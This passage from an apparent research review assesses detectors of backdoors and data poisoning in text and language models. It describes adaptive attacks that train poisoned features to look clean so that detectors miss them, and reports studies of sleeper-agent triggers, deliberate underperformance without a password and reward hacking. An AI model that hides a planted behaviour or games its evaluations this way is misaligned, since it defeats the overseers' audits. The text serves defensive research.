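Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade a detector that examines the model's hidden layers. An adaptive attack is, and may, for example, try to keep the features of poisoned samples close to those of clean ones. In principle, a trigger can move a review into the middle of the target class. Whether an attacker can achieve this in practice depends partly on what they control. An attacker who supplies a finished model controls the whole training run and can train the model to hide the trigger's effect. If the attacker only contributes training data, they choose some of the samples and the victim trains the model.

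### Attackers who control the training run

Chen and colleagues repeated three of their attacks on SST-2 with models trained to keep poisoned features close to clean ones. The table gives the false acceptance rates (FARs) in percent for these attacks and their ordinary versions. They again set the threshold to allow a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% on clean validation texts.

| Attack | Version | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
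|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Ordinary | 97.99 | 17.43 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rare word | Adaptive | 83.22 | 17.76 | 98.74 | 1.48 |
| Inserted sentence | Ordinary | 91.89 | 100.00 | 43.60 | 0.27 |
| Inserted sentence | Adaptive | 79.69 | 100.00 | 98.75 | 10.16 |
| Embedding poisoning | Ordinary | 99.63 | 16.23 | 5.58 | 0.00 |
| Embedding poisoning | Adaptive | 97.44 | 19.56 | 73.00 | 0.00 |

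DAN still catches most of the poisoned sentences, but with an inserted sentence as the trigger, the attack raises DAN's FAR from 0.27% to 10.16%. If an attacker submits ten triggered texts and each has an independent 10.16% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 66%, compared with 3% for the ordinary attack. However, the rejected texts might alert the user.

The attack was aimed at DAN but did far more damage to RAP, which adds a word to the text and measures how much the model's confidence falls. For two of the three attacks, RAP did slightly worse than random flagging. Running it alongside DAN would therefore have helped little. Chen and colleagues do not explain why RAP did so badly. Perhaps when a triggered text has features like those of a clean text, the added word also changes the model's confidence as it would for a clean text. ONION, which does not use the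 suspect model to compute its scores, gave almost the same results as before.

Chen and colleagues also examined why DAN still worked. The training had greatly reduced the overall distance between poisoned and clean texts, but the poisoned texts remained far away at certain layers. DAN takes the largest normalised distance over all layers, so one such layer is enough to detect a poisoned text. They conclude that reducing the distance at every layer at once is difficult, and that current techniques do not fully succeed.

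To defeat DAN, a stronger attacker would have to bring triggered texts within the normal range of clean texts at all twelve layers while still making the model give the target label. DAN accepts 95% of clean texts, so it tolerates a good deal of variation, and the features would not have to match those of clean texts exactly. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that evading DAN is hard with the technique they used, but they don't show that it is impossible. The explanation also depends on taking the maximum over layers, because a text that is abnormal at only one layer might well pass the version of DAN that averages over them.

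The test covers only SST-2, where DAN had its lowest average FAR against ordinary attacks. FARs against adaptive attacks could be much higher on Twitter or with DeBERTa, where DAN already missed many texts in some ordinary attacks. The FARs also exclude triggered texts that the model does not assign to the target class, so they cannot show whether hiding the features weakened the backdoor.

### Adaptive tests of BadActs and DUP

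Yi and colleagues tested BadActs, and Hu and colleagues tested DUP, against the same kind of attacker, also on SST-2. Their results cover the whole defence, including the repair of inputs in BadActs and the unlearning of the trigger in DUP. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence, in percent. For BadActs, the rates are 100% minus the published accuracy on poisoned texts, since SST-2 has only two classes.

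| Trigger | BadActs, ordinary | BadActs, adaptive | DUP, ordinary | DUP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 18.86 | 25.00 | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| Inserted sentence | 31.25 | 32.68 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Style | 53.73 | 61.62 | 5.81 | 12.28 |
| Syntax | 42.76 | 56.36 | 5.48 | 8.44 |

Yi and colleagues describe the decline for BadActs as moderate, which is fair for the rare word and the inserted sentence. But the adaptive syntax attack still succeeds on more than half of the triggered texts. A model without a backdoor misclassified only 18.20% of such texts in their experiments, so the backdoor probably causes most of these successes. Their explanation, which resembles the one for DAN, is that the attack brought poisoned texts closer to clean ones overall, but some neurons still had abnormal activations.

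This test probably did not involve NAS, the score BadActs uses to choose which inputs to repair. In the main experiments on SST-2, BadActs classified between 88% and 90% of clean texts correctly. In the adaptive test, its accuracy on clean texts was only 82% to 86% for the ordinary attacks, while its accuracy on poisoned texts was the same or higher. Yi and colleagues also found lower accuracy on clean texts and higher accuracy on poisoned ones when they repaired every input instead of using NAS to select them. If they did so here too, the test measures how well the repair withstands an adaptive attack, but not whether NAS would still detect the poisoned texts.

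The results for DUP are better, but they are also weak evidence about its detector, MS. In the ordinary syntax attack on BERT, MS missed 43.97% of the triggered texts, yet unlearning reduced the attack success rate from 89.69% to 5.48%. DUP evidently needs to find only some of the poisoned texts to remove the backdoor. Detection could therefore have become much worse under the adaptive attack while barely affecting the final success rate.

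Hu and colleagues say DUP resists the adaptive attack because part of MS measures how features change from layer to layer. They argue that this change still looks abnormal after the attack reduces the distances. However, in their tests of ordinary attacks, adding this measure raised the AUROC on BERT by at most about one percentage point. It may contribute more when the distances are less informative, but they do not report the AUROC of either part of MS under the adaptive attack. DAN is the only one of the three text defences with published detection results under an adaptive attack.

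### Attackers who control only some of the training data

An attacker who only contributes data cannot train the victim's model to hide the trigger. But Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that poisoned samples do not always separate from clean ones, even when the attacker controls only some of the training data. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes two attacks designed to make poisoned samples harder to separate, Adap-Blend, from the same paper by Qi, Xie and colleagues, and TaCT.

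The table gives each detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in percent. A dash means SCAn did not identify the poisoned class.

| Detector | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-100 | Adap-Blend, Tiny ImageNet | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, CIFAR-100 | TaCT, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.40, 21.51 | 9.60, 1.21 | 3.00, 3.60 | 98.20, 17.14 | 2.80, 1.39 | 9.00, 3.41 |
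| SCAn | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Beatrix | 40.80, 3.72 | 13.60, 3.81 | 7.00, 5.32 | 46.50, 2.74 | 3.20, 4.21 | 35.00, 5.21 |
| FLARE | 1.00, 9.90 | 0.20, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.49 | 88.10, 2.73 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.50 |
| AGPD | 97.00, 0.17 | 94.20, 1.08 | 97.67, 33.43 | 95.20, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.06 | 98.00, 36.00 |
| CT | 0.00, 5.57 | 98.60, 0.41 | 85.00, 3.92 | 82.70, 4.98 | 95.20, 1.50 | 99.50, 1.58 |
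| SPECTRE | 83.40, 0.17 | 17.20, 0.84 | 56.00, 0.13 | 91.80, 0.17 | 85.20, 0.07 | 89.00, 0.02 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.00, 5.01 | 78.60, 5.05 | 29.33, 5.02 | 91.00, 5.01 | 17.60, 5.01 | 79.00, 5.00 |
| SCR | 98.60, 3.57 | 99.80, 0.62 | 98.67, 0.30 | 99.80, 5.94 | 100.00, 0.98 | 100.00, 0.56 |

Yang and colleagues count a true positive rate below 80% as a failure. By this standard, only SCR passes all six tests. SCAn and Beatrix fail all six, and FLARE and SAM-Beatrix pass only the TaCT test on CIFAR-10. PSBD passes both CIFAR-10 tests but also flags about a fifth of the clean images in them.

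CT and AGPD come closest to SCR, with five passes each. Neither depends only on where samples lie in feature space, which may be why they do better against attacks that reduce separation there. But in its two passes on Tiny ImageNet, AGPD also discarded a very large number of clean images. Against Adap-Blend, it found 293 of the 300 poisoned images but discarded about a third of the clean training set, or more than 33,000 images.

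SPECTRE passes four tests, but it is given the target class and the number of poisoned images in advance. It passes every TaCT test but finds only 17.20% of the images poisoned by Adap-Blend on CIFAR-100. SPECTRE's whitening therefore helps only in some cases when an attack reduces the separation between clean and poisoned features.

SCR also has FPRs of 3.57% and 5.94% on CIFAR-10, well above its average of 1.96% on that dataset. The higher rate, for TaCT, corresponds to about 2,900 clean images, more than half the size of a class, compared with 998 poisoned ones.

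These results are stronger evidence than a test against an attack the defender designed, because others created both attacks and one team ran all nine detectors against them. But both attacks are older than SCR, so neither accounts for its method. Yang and colleagues evaluate an attack designed for SCR separately, in an appendix.

### What a convincing test requires

In the adaptive tests of DAN, BadActs and DUP, the defenders designed the attacks on their own methods. If such an attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be poor, and the result does not show which. Defenders also have less reason than a real attacker to keep improving a failed attack. A passed test therefore shows that the detector resisted one attempt, but does not establish an upper limit on the FAR for other attacks.

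A defender can guarantee a limit on the FRR. If they set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 199 clean texts that they did not use to build the detector, a new clean text from the same source has at most a 10/200 = 5% chance of scoring above it, whatever the score measures. The defender cannot calculate a similar limit for the FAR, because the attacker chooses both the poisoned texts and the model that processes them. Chen and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods rest mainly on empirical observations, and that a defence with certified robustness would require a better understanding of why poisoned samples stand out.

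Without a guarantee, the best available evidence comes from a persistent attempt to break the detector. The attacker in such a test should know everything about the detector, including its threshold, and should target the score that the detector computes. The DUP test falls short of this because Hu and colleagues used the same general approach as the two earlier papers and copied the attack strength from them, although MS differs from DAN and NAS. For instance, MS takes its distances from only three layers, so a trigger's effect has fewer places to show up than with DAN. The three tests are also not fully independent, since they all use the same kind of attack and the DAN and BadActs papers share an author.

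The test should also vary how much weight the attacker puts on making features look normal. As this weight increases, either the detector should begin to miss poisoned samples or the backdoor should stop working. If neither happens, the attack probably has a flaw. The most important measure for the user is still the share of all triggered inputs that both fool the model and pass the detector. An attack that succeeds on 50% of inputs with an FAR of 40% gets 20% of them through, so it is more dangerous than one that always succeeds but has an FAR of 10%. For a defence that also repairs inputs or models, researchers should report this share both for the detector alone and for the whole defence.

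Testing one attack at a time can also be misleading. *TED-LaST* (2025) notes that defenders have developed methods against particular evasion techniques, but an attacker who poisons data can combine several in one attack. Tests should therefore include combinations. Tests of SCR should also include attacks with several target classes, since its screening assumes only one.

Some newer detectors look at how a sample changes from layer to layer, so an attacker must hide those changes too. *TED++* (2025) ranks a sample relative to clean ones at each layer and flags it if the sequence of ranks is unusual. The paper reports near-perfect detection with only five clean examples per class, and better results than earlier methods under adaptive attacks. The developers again ran the evaluation themselves, so the results would be more convincing if other researchers tried to defeat the method and failed.

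A detector's worst result matters more than its average because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. CT found 77% of the poisoned images on average over the six tests with Adap-Blend and TaCT, but it found none in the test with Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10.

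## Experiments on large generative language models

The largest models Hu and colleagues tested had three billion parameters, but they still sorted texts into a few classes. A model that writes free text has no classes, so a detector can't measure distances from class means. It can use a single mean for all clean prompts, as MS does. But clean prompts to a chatbot may ask for a recipe, a legal summary or code, so their features vary far more than those of film reviews, and a trigger has to stand out against all of this variation.

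The defender must also choose which token's features to use (a token is a word or word fragment). DAN uses the features of BERT's start marker, which can draw on the whole text. In a typical generative model, a token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's features carry no information about a later trigger. Detectors often use the last token of the prompt instead, although a backdoor might take effect only later, while the model is generating text.

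Other defences also have trouble with generative models. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* explains that tests such as STRIP and RAP depend on class probabilities, and that filters such as ONION are impractical for long prompts.

### Distances in language-model activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag inputs that a model processes unusually, whether or not a trigger is the cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned both models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and by a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The second set of names works much like a set of triggers.

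The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the "Alice" names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds, so a detector had to accept new names and harder questions as normal. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over the tasks.

| Score | Data available to the detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted prompts | 81.6 | 74.1 |
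| Local outlier factor | Trusted prompts | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| SPECTRE's score, modified | Trusted prompts and unlabelled test prompts | 93.6 | 79.1 |

The local outlier factor flags a point if the data around it are sparser than the data around its neighbours. SPECTRE's score did best because the method could search the test prompts for a direction in which many of them deviated. However, anomalous prompts were common among the test prompts, whereas poisoned samples are usually rare in a training set.

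Detection performance varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. For addition, the Mahalanobis distances combined over all layers separated the two groups perfectly in Llama. For sentiment, the detectors averaged only 52.8% on the same model, although it had learned the faulty rule. Mostly the same tasks were hard whichever score was used, and the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

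Mahalanobis distance never did well when the squared gap between the two groups' means was below 1% of the features' total variance, and it rarely did badly when the gap was above 10%. The earlier Gaussian calculation gives a similar pattern. Both models have 4,096 features per layer. If these varied equally and independently, a gap of 1% would add 41 to a squared Mahalanobis distance with a standard deviation of about 90, and a gap of 10% would add 410. Even the 1% gap would be more than six standard deviations along the line between the means, so projecting the features onto that line would separate the groups.

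*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a worse result for a language model with a planted backdoor. In at least one test, Mahalanobis distance was close to random even though the backdoor was well established, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. The paper also cites a 2024 demonstration that attackers can defeat such detectors by penalising separability during training. A similar attack on BERT had raised DAN's false acceptance rate (FAR) to only about 10%.

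### Probes that have seen the trigger

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, used linear probes to look for traces of triggers in language models' features. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 40 language models, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor and layer, the testers computed the difference between the mean features of prompts that activated the backdoor and prompts that did not, then projected the features of new prompts onto that difference.

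At the best layer for each backdoor, the probe's AUROC averaged 93.5%, with a median of 99.3%. However, a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot train such a probe. The testers also cut off each triggered prompt directly after the trigger, so they read the trigger's last token, but in a real prompt other text might follow the trigger.

The timing of the attacker's response mattered more than any other factor examined. The best probes averaged 99.8% when training had placed the response immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. The last token of a prompt may therefore contain less information about a backdoor that acts later.

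TrojAI's competition for image classifiers included another detector that uses activations. Its developers trained it on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, to reject triggered images. Like the probes, it learned from labelled examples of triggers. In the competition, 20% of the attacks still succeeded, and clean models classified 91% of clean images correctly. Methods for finding poisoned training data were outside the programme's scope.

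### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A defender can avoid much of the variation between prompts by comparing each prompt's features with a prediction of what they should be. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 across clean prompts and a trigger raises it by 5. If the feature is Gaussian, a detector that flags the highest 5% of clean prompts misses 87% of triggered ones. If a clean model can predict the feature for each prompt with an error whose standard deviation is only 1, the trigger shifts the feature by five standard deviations of that error, and the detector misses only 0.04% of triggered prompts.

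Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, obtain these predictions by training a public model that they assume to be clean. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 harmless prompts and record its activations. If sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and rₗ(x) is the public model's, training minimises the average of

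∑ₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

The public model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but the harmless prompts give it no reason to learn the hidden behaviour. Each new prompt then gets a score from the remaining difference, either the distance summed over layers or

score(x) = ∑ₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

This cosine score ignores the lengths of the vectors and usually separated triggered prompts more sharply.

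The researchers tested 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters. They planted four of the backdoors themselves and obtained four others from third parties. The remaining models showed possible censorship, deliberate underperformance on tests, or reward hacking (cheating on a task's grading system).

To imitate an audit, they scored 518 groups of ten prompts written by Claude Opus 4.7, which had no information about the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. They measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 0.5 when that group comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth.

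The table gives the results for the cosine score. The z-scores are for separate prompts that contain or nearly match the trigger, and are measured in standard deviations above a harmless group.

| Suspect and condition | nDCG (random order) | z, trigger | z, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own backdoor: obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Own backdoor: racist prompt | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
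| Own backdoor: emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Own backdoor: policy question from a federal employee | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent: fixed deployment marker | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5: lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 (0.20) | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| SPY Lab 3: fixed suffix | 0.85 (0.31) | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| SPY Lab 5: fixed suffix | 0.80 (0.31) | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5: sensitive political topics | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
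| DeepSeek: sensitive political topics | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2: underperformance without a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: reward hacking | 1.00 (0.14) | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Prompts with the trigger stand out clearly for all eight backdoors. In six of the eight, the near-misses also average above 1.645, the threshold that Haselhorst and colleagues use for the highest 5%. This helps an auditor, because harmless questions about Harry Potter can point to an unknown trigger, but a filter for individual inputs would wrongly reject many of them.

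An arbitrary suffix or password has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it. The high rankings for the SPY Lab models may instead come partly from requests for harmful content, since two independently trained models can differ in how they refuse such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues also made the ranking test somewhat easier by specifying a few prompt groups to be close to a trigger. They acknowledge both limitations and say the second affects the reward-hacking result most.

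They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to those of the original public model, and concluded that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing its behaviour. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In one version, the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggered prompts, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st place. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed that group. However, the backdoor had become less precise and also responded to 8% of prompts that should not have activated it.

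### Filtering fine-tuning data

GraCeFul, the method proposed in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cleans a dataset before anyone fine-tunes a model on it. It uses gradients, which describe how training on a sample would change the model's weights. For each sample, the developer

1. computes the gradient for the output layer, which turns the final features into scores for every possible next token;
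2. applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keeps the slowest 1/64;
3. reduces the result to 32 numbers.

Hierarchical clustering then divides the samples into two groups, and the developer discards the smaller one.

The experiments tested Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on four question-answering datasets, using three attacks that insert words or a sentence. About 10% of the samples were poisoned. The next table compares GraCeFul with CUBE, which clusters hidden states, against the sentence-insertion attack on Llama-2-7B. Recall is the true positive rate. Precision, the share of removed samples that were poisoned, is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores. All figures are percentages.

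| Dataset | CUBE: recall, precision | GraCeFul: recall, precision | Accuracy after CUBE | Accuracy after GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100, 34 | 89, 100 | 38.93 | 46.11 |
| FreebaseQA | 100, 24 | 100, 100 | 59.55 | 63.20 |
| NQ | 100, 14 | 99.6, 100 | 65.10 | 74.95 |
| CoQA | 100, 20 | 99.8, 100 | 69.08 | 71.49 |

CUBE removed every poisoned sample, but on NQ it also removed about two thirds of the clean ones. GraCeFul removed almost no clean samples. It missed 11% of the poisoned samples on WebQA, but the attack success rate after training, counting only exact matches with the expected output, was still 0%. It was also faster, taking 40 minutes on CoQA, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for fine-tuning without a defence.

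Since GraCeFul runs before fine-tuning, the separation cannot come from a backdoor that the model has learned from these samples. The gradient suggests another source. Apart from a constant, it is

G = ∑ₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

where hₜ is the final feature vector at position t, pₜ the model's probabilities for the next token, and yₜ a vector with a 1 for the token in the training response and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore depends on the response as well as on the features. In these experiments, every poisoned response ended with the same sentence, which told the reader to click on a link. That alone could have made the gradients similar, so an attacker who varies the response might be harder to detect.

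GraCeFul would also remove clean samples from a dataset that nobody had poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same filtering problem. Its possible triggers include word combinations and syntax, but the attackers it considers also add malicious outputs "with specific patterns" to the responses.

### Auditing a whole model

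Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether hidden states help an auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model. In both studies, the poisoned behaviour needs no inserted trigger.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) mixes harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless fine-tuning data and tries to determine whether a fine-tuned model is contaminated. It runs 10 to 30 medical prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned model and takes the difference between their hidden states. It passes this difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a feature vector with a few directions from a large learned set. It then drops the directions associated with style, averages the squared length of the rest over the prompts, and compares the result with those for clean fine-tuned models.

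On Qwen2.5-0.5B, CANARY had an AUROC of 100% with only 1% of the data contaminated. Even when Parekh amplified the difference between the models' outputs, harmful text did not exceed his detection threshold until contamination reached 7.5%. In the abstract, he claims the result at 1% for four architectures, but he compared the architectures at higher rates, and CANARY's AUROC on SmolLM2-1.7B was only about 82% at 5%. His formula for the lowest detectable rate is doubtful because it assumes that the score grows in proportion to the contamination, whereas the separation on Qwen was almost the same at 1% (3.28 standard deviations) as at 20% (3.67).

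In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) try to find which task an attacker has poisoned. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model, for instance, to mention a particular name whenever it wrote a verse. An auditor ranks a list of 141 candidate tasks by how much the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models differ. The auditor then samples responses for the top three and searches for text that recurs only in the fine-tuned model's responses.

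| Signal used to rank the tasks | Poisoned task in the top three, of 108 models |
|---|---|
| Random order | About 2 |
| Hidden states, compared with the base model | 25 |
| Attention outputs, compared with the base model | 29 |
| Next-token probabilities | 73 |
| Hidden states or attention outputs, also compared with clean fine-tuned models | 108 |

The probability signal used more prompts than the other signals, but it still found 66 tasks when all signals used the same prompts. The complete method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 models and raised no false alarms on eight clean models.

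The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. CANARY compares a suspect model with clean fine-tuned models, and hidden states also did very well in Sun and colleagues' tests when such models were available. But a method can identify the target task without detecting poisoning. In three pairs of models, attention outputs ranked the target task first in both the poisoned model and a clean model trained on the same task. CANARY may be less prone to mistaking clean fine-tuning for poisoning, since fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona did not raise its score.

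The two studies also test different outputs. Parekh bases the claim that hidden states reveal contamination first on generated text, while Sun and colleagues use next-token probabilities, which can change before the text does. Parekh compared CANARY with a measure of these probabilities only for recognizing individual harmful prompts, where both had an AUROC of 96%. The training method may also matter. Sun and colleagues mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When Parekh restricted fine-tuning to a small LoRA adapter, CANARY's AUROC fell to between 81.5% and 86.2%.

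Neither method scores individual training samples, so a developer who learns that a model is contaminated still has to find the poisoned ones. Sun and colleagues tested an existing activation-based score on single responses from the poisoned models. Its AUROC for detecting responses with the attacker's content was 51.9%, barely better than chance.

### Evidence from released models

None of these studies reports feature-level detection on a deployed system or in a real poisoning incident. The closest is Haselhorst and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models released for general use. Prompts on politically sensitive topics in China stood out in Qwen, but only weakly in DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten. The same topics did not stand out when the researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the signal in Qwen is probably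 not a general effect of instruction tuning. The signal does not establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, and the researchers do not claim that it does.
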